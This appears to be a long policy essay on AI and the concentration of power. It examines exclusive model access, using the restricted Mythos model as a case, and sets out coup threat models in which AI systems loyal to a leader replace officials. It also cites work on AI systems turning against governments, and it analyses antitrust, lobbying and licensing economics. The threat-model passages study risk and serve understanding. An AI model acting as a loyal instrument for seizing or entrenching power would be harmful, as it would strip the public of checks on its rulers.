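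Exclusive access is the least complete of the three explanations. When Filan asked whether a head of government could stage a coup with exclusive access alone, Davidson answered that this was "a lot less clear". He thought the leader would mainly use the AI's advice to get loyal systems into the army and the civil service. Without those systems, the leader would need AI that could rapidly design and build new weapons, and Davidson called claims that AI could do this more like science fiction.

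The obvious objection is that AI capabilities spread quickly. Training costs are falling fast, and according to Goldstein and Salib, the best free models were only about six months behind the leading ones. If the opposition, the newspapers and the courts can all use AI as good as the president's within six months, the president has little time to exploit the advantage.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of earlier progress, while courts, elections and legislatures would still take as long as they do now. Even so, a large lead may not last long enough for a developer to take control of a state. Diffusion protects the public when the lead is much shorter than the time it takes to turn a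 capability into that control. Forethought's case depends on AI shortening that time and on the leading developer extending its lead, for example by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on its rivals.

Diffusion may also be slower for the capabilities that matter most here, because developers have good reasons not to release them. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic began giving about 150 organisations a preview of its Mythos model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). It withheld the preview from everyone else because the model was so good at finding security flaws. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) presents as a Mythos model with safeguards, but it kept Mythos itself restricted.

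This history partly supports the objection. The public waited only about two months for a model of the same class, and 150 organisations, including the US government, are far too many for a conspiracy. But people outside that group had no date for getting the cybersecurity abilities. Falling training costs could help them only if a competitor built an equally capable model and released it without the same restrictions.

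The restrictions also left users dependent on whoever decided who could have access. In June a US export order shut down some versions of the model. The companies Dragos and Cisco kept their preview access, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its own, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Later that month the US authorities allowed limited access to Mythos 5, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). (A later section examines how the government came to select users.)

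The Mythos case shows that a developer acting for sensible reasons can create exclusive access to a model, and that a government can then take over the decision about who gets it. It doesn't show that anyone could use a restricted model to take over a state, because finding flaws in software falls far short of commanding an army, and defenders can use the same ability to repair the flaws. Anthropic has widened access for that purpose, as it explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

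### Armies, courts and heads of government

A company with a large lead in AI still has no soldiers. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people suggest. Steckler is writing about AI systems that turn against governments on their own, but the objection also applies to a company's leaders. Forethought accepts that nobody today could build a private army quickly or secretly, but argues that AI might one day automate both the design and the manufacture of weapons, so that few people would have to know. This is one of the most speculative parts of the argument, because it requires machines that can replace factory workers as well as engineers.

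The objection is much weaker against a head of government, who already commands an army. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a writer using the name nonplus estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Company-led routes add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. These numbers are largely gut feeling, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages.

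The two largest risks in this estimate are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Neither partner would want to check the other, and the company's AI could replace officials who might have restrained the government. Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* finds no predictable balance between the US government and AI companies at present, and points to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026. That dispute is at least evidence that the two sides had not joined forces.

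Courts are a weaker obstacle than they may seem, because a judge can't enforce a ruling alone. If a court orders a prisoner released, somebody has to open the cell. Officials usually obey such orders even when their superiors would rather they didn't. AI systems loyal to the head of government might not, which would leave the court with legal powers it couldn't use.

Still, even if there is a possible way around each obstacle, it doesn't follow that anyone could get around all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not evidence for the whole path. An argument also has to explain why attempts to stop the catastrophe would fail. Forethought gives reasons why attempts to stop a coup would fail, but supports many of them with invented scenarios, since no army has yet replaced its soldiers. There is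 much better historical evidence for the starting premise that rulers need people who can refuse.

### Slower routes

A country can also lose its checks on power without a coup. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that gradual changes matter as well as deliberate power grabs. Some of these changes need far less capable AI than a coup would, and a government can begin them with existing AI.

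Surveillance is the clearest case. A secret police force would need a great many people to read everyone's letters, so it has to choose whom to watch. AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). This weakens a check that came partly from the shortage of people to do the watching and partly from their refusal to do it. A model can be useful for surveillance without being perfectly accurate, and even an inaccurate one may frighten people into silence.

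AI also helps people resist coercive power. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) notes that activists use it to organise and to hold governments accountable, and that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. But these benefits need not offset the power AI gives the state, because a dissident with the same model as the police still lacks their cameras, records and power of arrest.

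Control over information could weaken the public debate that elections depend on as a check. A government can use AI to censor far more material than human censors could read. A developer has a less visible influence if millions of people get their news and advice from its model, because a slight political bias would be hard to notice in any one conversation. Anthropic considers it healthy to rely on AI for information only if people's trust in the AI responds to how reliable it is. That requires other sources they can check it against.

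The last route is dependence on a few systems. Three developers receive most of what businesses spend on model APIs, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that a failure at one of them could disrupt many companies at once. A supplier could also threaten to cause such a disruption. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Such a threat works only while the customer has no alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate work to AI may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

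Governments might also come to depend on AI companies for revenue. Governments funded by oil are often less accountable because they don't need taxes from ordinary citizens. Forethought suggests that large tax revenues from AI could have a similar effect. Citizens would then lose some influence over their government, even if nobody had planned it.

### Domination without abuse

According to republican political theory, a tradition that draws on Roman ideas of liberty, people are harmed if nothing could stop the developer from misusing its models or the president from defying the courts, even if neither ever does so. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this theory to AI.

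Hamilton uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. A standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. Republican theorists, who don't define freedom as merely the absence of interference, consider this slave unfree because the slave depends on the master's continuing kindness and has to behave accordingly. People under an unaccountable ruler do the same when they keep their opinions to themselves in case the ruler's mood changes. They lose freedom as soon as the ruler has this power, even if nobody ever abuses it.

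Under this definition, a powerful company does not dominate a customer who can sue for breach of contract or move to a competitor. ENISA was closer to being dominated, because it depended on a model that the US government could take away and had no vote in American elections. Anthropic's instruction that Claude should refuse even Anthropic resembles the kindly master's promise. It may be sincere and well kept, but it gives the public little independent protection if only Anthropic can enforce it.

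Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, defend the older view of freedom as non-interference. They can argue that a master's power matters because it makes interference likely, and that a developer with a good record and strong safeguards takes away very little freedom. Good behaviour could therefore satisfy them, but republican philosophers would also want someone outside the company to have the power to hold it to account.

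Automation may reduce domination. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that an algorithm applies a rule without an official's moods, prejudices or discretion. A benefits claimant might prefer that to a hostile clerk. But Sparks and Jayaram add the condition that citizens must have equal influence over the people who run the algorithm. Otherwise it carries out its owner's will more consistently than a clerk would.

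### What matters instead of prices

None of these routes depends on high prices. A government could buy an obedient AI workforce at cost, a model with a concealed loyalty could be free to download, and a capability kept for exclusive use may have no price. Low prices can make matters worse, because cheaper AI lets a government watch more people for the same money.

The size and duration of a capability lead are more informative, but public rankings compare only the models that developers make available for testing. Forethought notes that, by April 2025, companies were already using new models internally months before releasing them. A ranking might therefore show two developers as equal when one has a much stronger model in private use.

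Internal use is also riskier if the chief executive alone can devote most of a company's computing power to a model without safeguards than if several people with different interests must agree. Forethought wants boards, employees, auditors and legislators to have AI as good as the executives' wherever this is safe, and Hadshar favours giving several branches of government the best systems. A legislature could then use these systems to examine plans that a president had made with AI.

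Sharing a hacking tool is also dangerous, because each additional user could misuse it. For capabilities that are too risky to share, Forethought recommends that trusted outsiders at least be able to monitor how insiders use them. Outsiders can do this only if they know the capability exists. In April 2025 developers had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, though some of the licensing proposals in a later section would give outsiders a view of those models. People could argue over who should have Mythos because Anthropic had told them about it. If the company had kept quiet, ENISA would have had no access and no reason to ask for it.

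## When market concentration becomes political power, and when it does not

A company could coerce people with AI without having a large share of any market, but market power could help it gain political influence. It could spend its profits on lobbying and election campaigns. If it had only a few rivals, it could more easily agree with them on what to ask the government for. A government with no other supplier might be afraid to offend it. The company could also use its revenue to buy the computing power needed to develop more capable AI than its rivals.

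Louis Brandeis, who later became a US Supreme Court justice, proposed in 1914 that firms with market power would also seek political power. His modern followers, the neo-Brandeisians, want antitrust law to take this into account. Economists have tested part of the idea with lobbying records, and the results support a modest version of it.

### The political purpose of antitrust law

In *The Political Content of Antitrust*, Pitofsky (1979) argued that courts misread the antitrust laws when they consider only economics. He described three political fears behind those laws: that concentrated economic power might put pressure on democracy, that a few private people might make decisions that affect everyone's welfare, and that the state might respond to an economy dominated by giant firms by taking control of it.

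Much of Pitofsky's evidence comes from the debates before Congress tightened merger law in 1950. Representative Celler, a sponsor of the bill, read out a report claiming that Germany's industrial monopolies had brought Hitler to power. Senator Kefauver, the other leading sponsor, warned that concentration ends in either fascism or nationalisation. These speeches are good evidence of what Congress feared, but not evidence that it was right. Pitofsky conceded that nobody can prove that massive economic concentration is incompatible with democracy.

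Celler's report also claimed that concentrated industry makes it easier for a government to mobilise for war. In this case the government gains power over companies, rather than the reverse. The claim applies to frontier AI because a president could commandeer the best models more easily from three developers than from thirty.

Pitofsky's cautious remedy was to let political concerns influence general rules, such as the market share at which a merger becomes illegal, while keeping economic concerns paramount. He wouldn't have protected small companies from more efficient rivals. In one of his examples, a wealthy family buys the leading newspaper in each of America's 20 largest cities. Newspapers in different cities hardly compete for readers, so prices might not change, but the family would control much of the country's news.

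The main opposing view is that antitrust law should protect consumer welfare. People who apply this standard usually estimate changes in prices or output (Hovenkamp, 2023). Shapiro (2018), in *Antitrust in a time of populism*, supports tougher merger enforcement and close scrutiny of the largest technology companies, but considers antitrust law and its institutions "ill suited" to deal directly with corporate political power. He also warned, in a passage quoted by Vaheesan (2018), that considering political power in enforcement decisions could dangerously politicise them.

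Shapiro's warning is especially relevant to AI. An official who could block a developer's merger because the developer seemed too influential could also threaten to block the merger because the developer's models had embarrassed the government. Vaheesan favours antitrust based on clear rules, so that nobody has to weigh economic and political effects case by case. A fixed limit on market share would leave officials less room for favouritism, though it would also stop some harmless mergers.

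Erik Hovenkamp (2026), in *Economics or Populism*, argues that campaign finance law and other rules on political activity are much better suited to the problem of corporate political power. He adds that breaking up large firms would do little, because small firms have a constitutional right to pool their advocacy in trade associations. Woll (2019) is less hopeful about such rules. She writes that although the United States has by far the most developed regulation of lobbying and campaign money, regulation does not seem well equipped to restrain corporate power in politics.

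### Why a merger might increase lobbying

One of the two main reasons to expect more lobbying when firms are few is that small groups find it easier to organise, an idea that goes back to the economist Mancur Olson. If a thousand companies would all benefit from a law, each is tempted to let the others pay for the campaign. Pitofsky compared political campaigns with price-fixing cartels, which are notoriously hard to hold together when they have many members. He admitted that there was little or no data on whether the comparison holds.

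The other reason is competition. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) use a simple model in *Political Power and Market Power* to show that competing firms lose part of what they gain from lobbying. Suppose the government keeps foreign products out of a market. Domestic firms can then sell more at a higher price, but each expands its output to win customers from the others, which pushes the price back down. A merged firm keeps more of the gain, so it will pay more for the protection.

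In the model, two firms sell the same product, which costs 1 per unit to make, at a price of

P = A + R − Q.

Q is their total output, A stands for the size of the market and R is the extra demand that they get from favourable regulation. The firms' combined profit is

2(A + R − 1)²/9 if they compete, and (A + R − 1)²/4 if they merge.

A small increase in R therefore adds 4(A + R − 1)/9 per unit of R to the combined profit of two competing firms, but (A + R − 1)/2 to the profit of a merged one. The firms offer the regulator money, information or other benefits in return for a higher R. The regulator weighs these against the harm to society, wR²/2, where a larger w means the regulator cares more about the harm.

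If A is 10 and w is 2, the competing firms spend 6.6 in total on lobbying and obtain an R of about 2.6. After merging, they spend 9 and obtain an R of 3. Lobbying spending rises by 36%, even though the merged firm starts no larger than the two firms combined.

The result depends on both firms wanting the same regulation. If they want different rules, they lobby partly against each other, and a merger can reduce their total lobbying. AI companies have often disagreed, as OpenAI and IBM did about licensing at the 2023 Senate hearing. If two such companies merged, they might spend less on lobbying and still gain influence, because legislators would no longer hear one of them argue against the other.

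### What happened after American mergers

Cowgill and colleagues then tested the prediction on about 12,000 groups of American companies from 1999 to 2017. Each group was either a set of companies that eventually merged with one another or a single company that never merged. The researchers added up the lobbying spending of all the companies in a group, both before and after any merger, so two companies that each spent $100,000 before merging and $200,000 together afterwards would count as no change.

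The study uses two methods to measure how lobbying changes with mergers. The first compares each group's lobbying before and after its mergers, adjusting for revenue, industry trends and the election cycle. This could mislead if something else, such as a new foreign competitor, led companies both to merge and to lobby. To reduce this risk, the second method predicts each group's mergers from merger waves in the industries where the group earned its revenue, then measures how lobbying changes with the predicted mergers.

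| Effect of an average merger | Before-and-after comparison | Merger waves |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying per half-year | $69,000–74,000 more | $142,000–179,000 more |
| Donations by the company's political action committee (PAC) per half-year | $4,000–4,500 more, not always statistically significant | $9,000–11,000 more, only weakly significant |
| Chance of starting an in-house lobbying team | 1.5 percentage points higher | About 7 percentage points higher |

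Cowgill and colleagues estimate that mergers increased lobbying spending overall by roughly 15% to 35% of the merging firms' average. The effect was larger when the merging companies were big or in the same industry, as the model predicts. It also tended to last, because once a company had set up a lobbying team, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

The researchers checked two other explanations. Companies might lobby to get the merger itself approved, but lobbying spending hardly rose in the six months before a merger. A merged company might also lobby because it attracts more hostility from politicians. If so, its managers should talk more about political risk in calls with investors, but they did not.

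This is good evidence that mergers increase lobbying, although the researchers call their results "far from conclusive". It is much weaker evidence that mergers let companies control governments. The study measures what companies spent, not which policies they won, and the sums are small. The highest estimate is about $360,000 a year, less than 0.003% of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025. A merger between two frontier developers might have a far larger effect than the average merger, but the study includes no merger like that.

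Frontier AI has also become concentrated mainly because customers chose some companies' models, not because companies bought their rivals. Anthropic's share of business spending on APIs grew this way. The theoretical model applies to such a market only if competition has weakened, and the rapid fall in AI prices suggests that it has not.

### Concentrated industries without concentrated lobbying

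McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, examined nearly a million federal lobbying records from the same years and found little support for the neo-Brandeisian view. Across sectors, market concentration was negatively correlated with the concentration of lobbying, significantly so in some versions of the analysis. Concentrated industries also spent no larger a share of their revenue on lobbying, although they should if having fewer firms makes it easier to organise.

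On average, only 39 of the 100 companies with the highest revenue were also among the 100 that spent the most on lobbying. As companies grew, their lobbying grew more slowly than their revenue. This was equally true of the top firms in a sector and the rest.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. McCarty and Shahshahani compare industries that differ in many ways, such as how heavily the government regulates them, and call their work mainly descriptive. Cowgill and colleagues follow the same companies over time, which is a better way to find out what a merger causes. A merger could lead the merged company to lobby more while its competitors and their trade association also spend more, leaving the industry's lobbying no more concentrated. Cowgill and colleagues found that trade associations spent $154,000 to $209,000 more per half-year after an average merger in their industry.

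Together, the studies suggest that size alone does not explain the increase. Suppose a company's lobbying spending grows with the square root of its revenue. Two equal companies that merged would then spend 29% less than they had separately. Merging companies instead spent more, which fits the idea that they lobby more because they no longer compete with each other.

Smaller companies can also win favorable rules. McCarty and Shahshahani, in a summary of their research, describe a 2018 law that reduced how often banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets had to undergo stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a crisis. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, both of which later failed, had lobbied for the change. Signature had put Barney Frank, who helped write the original rules, on its board. The 12 banks above $250 billion got much less of what they wanted and now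 faced competitors with a lighter burden. Mid-sized AI companies could make the same appeal for lighter rules, and some legislators, such as Senator Hawley, who wants a light licence, are sympathetic.

### When politics protects market share

Political power can also increase market power, when a government protects a company from competition. The economist Luigi Zingales describes a circle in which money buys political power and political power brings in more money. He calls it the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that controlled the Florentine Republic. In his account, whether the circle takes hold depends on conditions such as campaign finance laws, the media market and the independence of prosecutors and judges.

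*Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) models this circle mathematically and finds that it has a limit. In the model, two firms compete, and one has better technology. A self-interested policymaker can shut out the weaker firm by setting a minimum technology standard that only the leader meets. The leader then shares its extra profit with the policymaker.

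At first, a better product wins the leader political protection, which strengthens its position. But the further ahead the leader gets, the less it needs protection. A leader that earns 60 with a competitor in the market and 100 without one would pay up to 40 to keep the competitor out. If its technology improves until it would earn 95 even with a competitor, it would pay no more than 5. The policymaker then does better to drop the protective standard and let the follower catch up, so that protection becomes valuable to the leader again.

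This limit doesn't help customers. The leader knows it will lose its protection if it gets too far ahead, so it stops investing just before that point. The market settles into a protected monopoly with stagnant technology. Callander and colleagues also consider a follower that leaves for good after being shut out for some time. The policymaker then has no competitor to threaten the leader with, so the leader invests more, but it also becomes a permanent monopolist.

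The limit also doesn't give much protection against concentrated political power. The policymaker stops protecting a runaway leader because the leader no longer needs help, so the policymaker has lost a way to influence it. If the leader's technology could be used to coerce people, outside control would matter most at this point.

The model is a useful account of how the circle could work, but it wasn't designed for frontier AI. It assumes that further investment eventually costs more than it is worth, whereas AI that improves AI might keep investment profitable for much longer. It also assumes a policymaker who cares about payments from companies, but a government that fears falling behind a rival country might protect its leading developer even without payments, because it wants the developer to keep investing.

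### Dependence and computing power

The other two channels matter more for AI than for most industries, but there is less evidence for them. McCarty and Shahshahani mention that business gains influence because politicians depend on it for investment and jobs, but that researchers have not yet studied this systematically. A government could depend even more on an AI supplier, because it might need the supplier's models to run its own offices.

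The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is a poor measure of a government's dependence on one AI developer. A tax authority that builds its systems around one developer's model and needs three years to replace it has a single supplier for those three years, even if five developers compete for new contracts. The developer could then ask for favours unrelated to price.

Governments can still use the law to limit a supplier's influence. The US government, for example, issued an export order against Anthropic's Mythos while its own agencies were using the company's technology. Dependence may therefore give a company more influence over a small foreign state than over the government that regulates it.

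In the last channel, a company uses sales revenue to buy computing power, and uses that computing power to gain a capability lead. *Concentrating Intelligence* takes this furthest, to a scenario in which AI could do every kind of cognitive work and the market for AI models would be the entire economy. Korinek and Vipra base their warning about an accumulation of power on this scenario, which they consider speculative but worth preparing for.

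An example from Korinek and Vipra shows that a company can build a leading model without first earning much from AI sales. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-ranked models in the world. A company that new had to rely mostly on investors' money. Korinek and Vipra conclude that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. This is more reassuring about monopoly than about political power, because a billionaire or a government could also pay for a capability lead without winning any customers.

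### Five sellers and an HHI of 2,000

Market concentration can be a very poor guide to political power. Suppose five developers each have 20% of a market worth $100 billion a year, so the HHI is 5 × 20² = 2,000. Their models are about equally good, customers can switch between them, and the courts and the press work normally.

Now suppose that four of the developers spend $6 billion a year on research and the fifth spends $12 billion, accepting lower profits. After some years the fifth has a far better model. It keeps this model for its own staff and goes on selling one no better than its competitors'. Customers have no reason to switch, so the HHI stays at 2,000. Even an index based on research spending would rise only to about 2,220. But the fifth developer's leaders now have exclusive access to the strongest AI, and people outside the company may not know it exists.

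In another version, all five models stay equal, but the government gives one office the power to decide who may use them. The companies keep their customers and prices, and the HHI is again 2,000. However, the office can now cut an opponent off from all five models. Suppose an opposition newspaper wants to use AI and each developer, deciding independently, has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the office decides for all of them and is just as likely to refuse, the newspaper has a 30% chance of losing access to every model.

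However, having more developers can make some abuses easier. Someone planning a coup might need only one developer to cooperate. If each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% with a single developer. This is a reason to take seriously Altman's remark that a few companies are easier to watch. But the other four developers could give the public equally good AI to expose or resist the plot.

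In the opposite case, a monopolist replaces the five companies. The HHI is 10,000, but a regulator caps the monopolist's prices, and anyone the company refuses to serve can appeal to a court. Auditors and several legislative committees can inspect its internal models, and no single official can give it orders. Customers may still suffer from slow innovation, but the company's leaders have little chance of using their AI to coerce anyone. If one minister took over all these controls, the minister would hold the concentrated power, while the HHI would still be 10,000.

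| Arrangement | HHI | Who could use or withhold AI without effective checks |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent developers with equal models | 2,000 | Nobody |
| Two of the five merge | 2,800 | Nobody, though the merged company may lobby more |
| One of the five keeps a far better model for itself | 2,000 | That developer's leaders |
| One office decides who may use all five developers' models | 2,000 | The head of the office, or whoever can give the office orders |
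| A monopolist that several independent bodies control | 10,000 | Nobody, while those bodies stay independent |
| A monopolist that one minister controls | 10,000 | The minister |

The merger raises the HHI by 800 points, more than enough for the US agencies to presume that it is illegal. It is also the only change in the table whose effect the research on lobbying predicts. An antitrust authority that looked only at market shares would examine the merger closely but miss the developer with the secret model and the office that controls access.

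### How much of this applies to AI

Of the ways market concentration can become political power, lobbying has the best evidence. Mergers have led American companies to lobby more, and nothing suggests that AI companies would be an exception. The evidence that firms organise more easily when there are fewer of them is mixed. Trade associations spend more after mergers, but concentrated industries don't devote more of their revenue to lobbying.

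It is harder to tell what AI companies gain from their political spending. Congress has not passed a licensing law, but that doesn't prove that developers blocked one, since most bills fail and some developers asked for licences. Total spending wouldn't settle the question either, because companies on opposite sides can cancel each other out. A better test would be to compare what each company asked for with what the final law contained, including exemptions that only a few companies could use.

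Market share and political protection plausibly reinforce each other, but nobody has measured this effect for frontier AI. The claim that governments will give way to a supplier they depend on rests on a few disputes, and in the clearest one the government used its legal power against the company.

Large revenues buy computing power, but they have not yet given any developer a decisive capability lead, and the idea that they could is still conjecture. This channel also has the greatest potential for coercion, because officials can refuse a company that lobbies them, but a large enough lead in AI might let its leaders act without them.

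## What licensing does to entry, prices and the number of developers

A licence would add to a developer's costs, and its effect on the number of developers would depend mostly on how large those added costs are relative to the cost of building a model. Licensing costs that frontier developers would hardly notice could drive a third of the sellers out of a smaller market.

### How a licence can keep developers out

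The most obvious barrier is the cost of complying. A developer has to test its model, secure its computers, document its work and employ people to deal with the licensor. Much of this cost is fixed, like the cost of training, so a company with few customers pays more per customer. A licence can be expensive even if there is no application fee. Carpenter and Ezell note in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the main cost of getting a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes from the experiments the company has to run before the agency decides.

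Waiting for approval also costs money, because the developer has already paid to train the model but can't yet sell it. An established company can keep selling its last approved model in the meantime, whereas a newcomer has no income. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) cites an estimate that federal reviews, including the delays they caused, made natural gas sold across state lines 5% to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state. A delay could do more harm in AI, because a model may stay competitive for only a few months.

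The risk that the licensor will refuse a model may also deter investors who would fund it if they knew it could be sold. Newcomers are at a disadvantage here too. Carpenter and Ezell write that a drug company with a good reputation at the regulator can expect a better chance of approval and a shorter wait, and a new company has no reputation yet.

Finally, established developers may influence what the licence requires. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Companies often prefer a barrier to entry over a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it.

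A licensing rule can limit competition without banning anyone if some firms find it harder to meet than others. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but just 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the railway. An AI standard could similarly favour some developers. OpenAI and Anthropic already have staff who document how they assess catastrophic risks, so a rule requiring such staff would cost them little extra. Companies that run their models on their own computers could comply with a duty to monitor every conversation, but a developer that lets anyone download its model could not.

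Stigler explained well why companies might want a licence, but his evidence that they usually get what they want was much weaker. He found that states had stricter truck weight limits where railway journeys were short, which he took as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that these states may have been more crowded, which would make heavy trucks more dangerous. They add that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article, which is hard to reconcile with his theory. OpenAI's call for licensing in 2023 is not clear evidence either, since a company could have made it because it feared its own technology or because it wanted protection from rivals.

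### A free-entry example

A simple model can show how much a licence of a given cost might matter. Suppose that n identical developers sell the same service, that each answer costs c to provide, and that the price falls as their total output Q rises:

P = a − bQ.

Here a is the highest price that any customer would pay. In the kind of competition named after the economist Augustin Cournot, each developer chooses its own output q and takes the others' output as given. It stops expanding when

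P − c = bq.

The left side is what the developer earns on one more answer. The right side is what it loses because the extra answer lowers the price of all its others. Since Q = nq, the price settles above cost by

P − c = (a − c)/(n + 1),

and each developer earns A/(n + 1)² before paying its fixed costs, where A = (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market. (A monopolist would earn A/4.)

Let K be the cost of entering the market, mainly for training, and f the cost of the licence. Developers keep entering as long as each can earn at least K + f, so their number is

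n = ⌊√(A/(K + f))⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The table applies this to two invented markets, one at the frontier and one for cheaper, more specialised models.

| Market | Licence cost | Developers | HHI | Price above cost, as a share of a − c | Each developer's profit after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (A = $110bn, K = $4bn) | None | 4 | 2,500 | 20% | $400m |
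| Frontier | $0.1bn | 4 | 2,500 | 20% | $300m |
| Frontier | $1bn | 3 | 3,333 | 25% | $1,875m |
| Smaller (A = $10.5bn, K = $0.1bn) | None | 9 | 1,111 | 10% | $5m |
| Smaller | $0.1bn | 6 | 1,667 | 14% | $14m |

A $100 million licence adds 2.5% to the cost of entry at the frontier, and no developers leave. In the smaller market it doubles the cost of entry, and three of the nine developers leave. If the customer willing to pay the most there would pay $10 above cost, the price rises from $1.00 to $1.43 above cost. The HHI is still below the US agencies' threshold of 1,800.

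A $1 billion licence removes one of the four frontier developers, and the other three gain from it. With four developers, each earns $4.4 billion and spends $4 billion. With three, each earns almost $6.9 billion and spends $5 billion, including the licence, so its profit more than quadruples. The three would therefore have a reason to lobby for an expensive licence, but not for the $100 million licence, which only lowers their profits.

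The sudden jumps come from rounding to whole numbers. The frontier market can support four developers as long as the licence costs no more than $400 million. The smaller market loses its ninth developer as soon as the licence costs more than $5 million.

### What the example leaves out

The formula describes where a market ends up, and getting there may take some time. If four developers had already trained their models when the government introduced a $1 billion licence, none would leave, because each would rather pay $1 billion than give up $4.4 billion. One would drop out only when it had to decide whether to spend another $4 billion on its next model. Frontier developers face that decision often, so the effect might appear within a year or two.

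The calculation also omits delay and the risk of refusal, but both are easy to add. Each of the four frontier developers can lose about 9% of its earnings before it makes a loss. If a model earns its money evenly over a year and sales lost to delay are never recovered, a wait of more than 33 days would make the fourth developer unprofitable even if the licence were free. Suppose instead that the licence costs $100 million, three established developers are sure of approval and a fourth has an 80% chance. The fourth can expect to earn 0.8 × 4.4 = $3.52 billion, which is less than the $4.1 billion it would have to spend. In this example, a month's delay or a one-in-five risk of refusal costs the developer more than the $100 million licence.

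A licence might also attract customers by reassuring wary buyers. If this raised A from $110 billion to $125 billion, a fourth developer could break even despite a $1 billion licence. The formula also leaves out any harm the licence prevents, although preventing harm is the usual reason for licensing.

Real developers are not identical, either. The one that left might have a weak model that few customers would miss, or it might be the one whose low prices kept the others' prices down. The example also leaves out innovation, although the OECD's figures suggest that AI customers benefit largely from how quickly one developer overtakes another. If approval slowed every new release, customers could lose a lot even with the same number of developers.

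### Evidence from other industries

Licensing can close an industry to new firms, as it did with American airlines. According to FindLaw (1998), there were 16 trunk airlines, which flew scheduled national and international routes, when Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act in 1938. Stigler wrote in 1971 that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new one since then. He also wrote that federal control over deposit insurance had cut the rate of entry into banking by 60%. In trucking, he reported, the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though more than 5,000 applications a year came in for new certificates and the freight the carriers moved grew enormously.

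A newcomer had to show that the public needed it, so these authorities could refuse a safe company because they thought the existing ones were enough. An AI licence based on a safety standard would give the licensor no such reason to refuse, so the airline case shows how far licensing can restrict entry, not how far it usually does. A vague safety standard could make AI licensing more like airline licensing by giving the licensor more discretion, which the next section examines.

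Ordinary red tape seems to have a much weaker effect on competition. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) counted the official procedures that a small company in each of 85 countries had to complete before it could open. Canada required two and the Dominican Republic 21. The average was about 10, which took at least 47 business days and cost 47% of annual income per person.

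The researchers compared these counts with a survey from 54 countries that rated local competition from 1 to 7. A country with twice as many procedures as another scored about 0.28 points lower. But poorer countries tend to have both more procedures and less competition. After the researchers adjusted for income, the difference fell to about 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no evidence that companies made higher profits where entry was harder.

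Countries with heavier entry regulation had more corruption, even after adjusting for income. Djankov and colleagues concluded that entry rules mainly benefit the officials who enforce them, who can collect bribes for letting companies in. They acknowledged that countries with many procedures may also differ in ways their data don't capture. We can infer little from the study about the size of any effect in AI, because it deliberately excluded industry-specific requirements. But it suggests that a licence can enrich or empower the licensor without doing much for established companies.

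A European privacy law offers a better test, because researchers could follow the same market before and after it took effect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites that year and recorded which outside companies supplied each site with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers and were more likely to have dropped the small ones. The HHI for suppliers rose 17%, from 146 to 171.

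Hardly any suppliers left the European market. The index rose because their customers became more cautious and may have seen large suppliers as less likely to get them into legal trouble. The free-entry formula does not include this effect. A bank that was accountable for its use of AI might likewise prefer the best-known licensed developer, even if a smaller one had the same licence.

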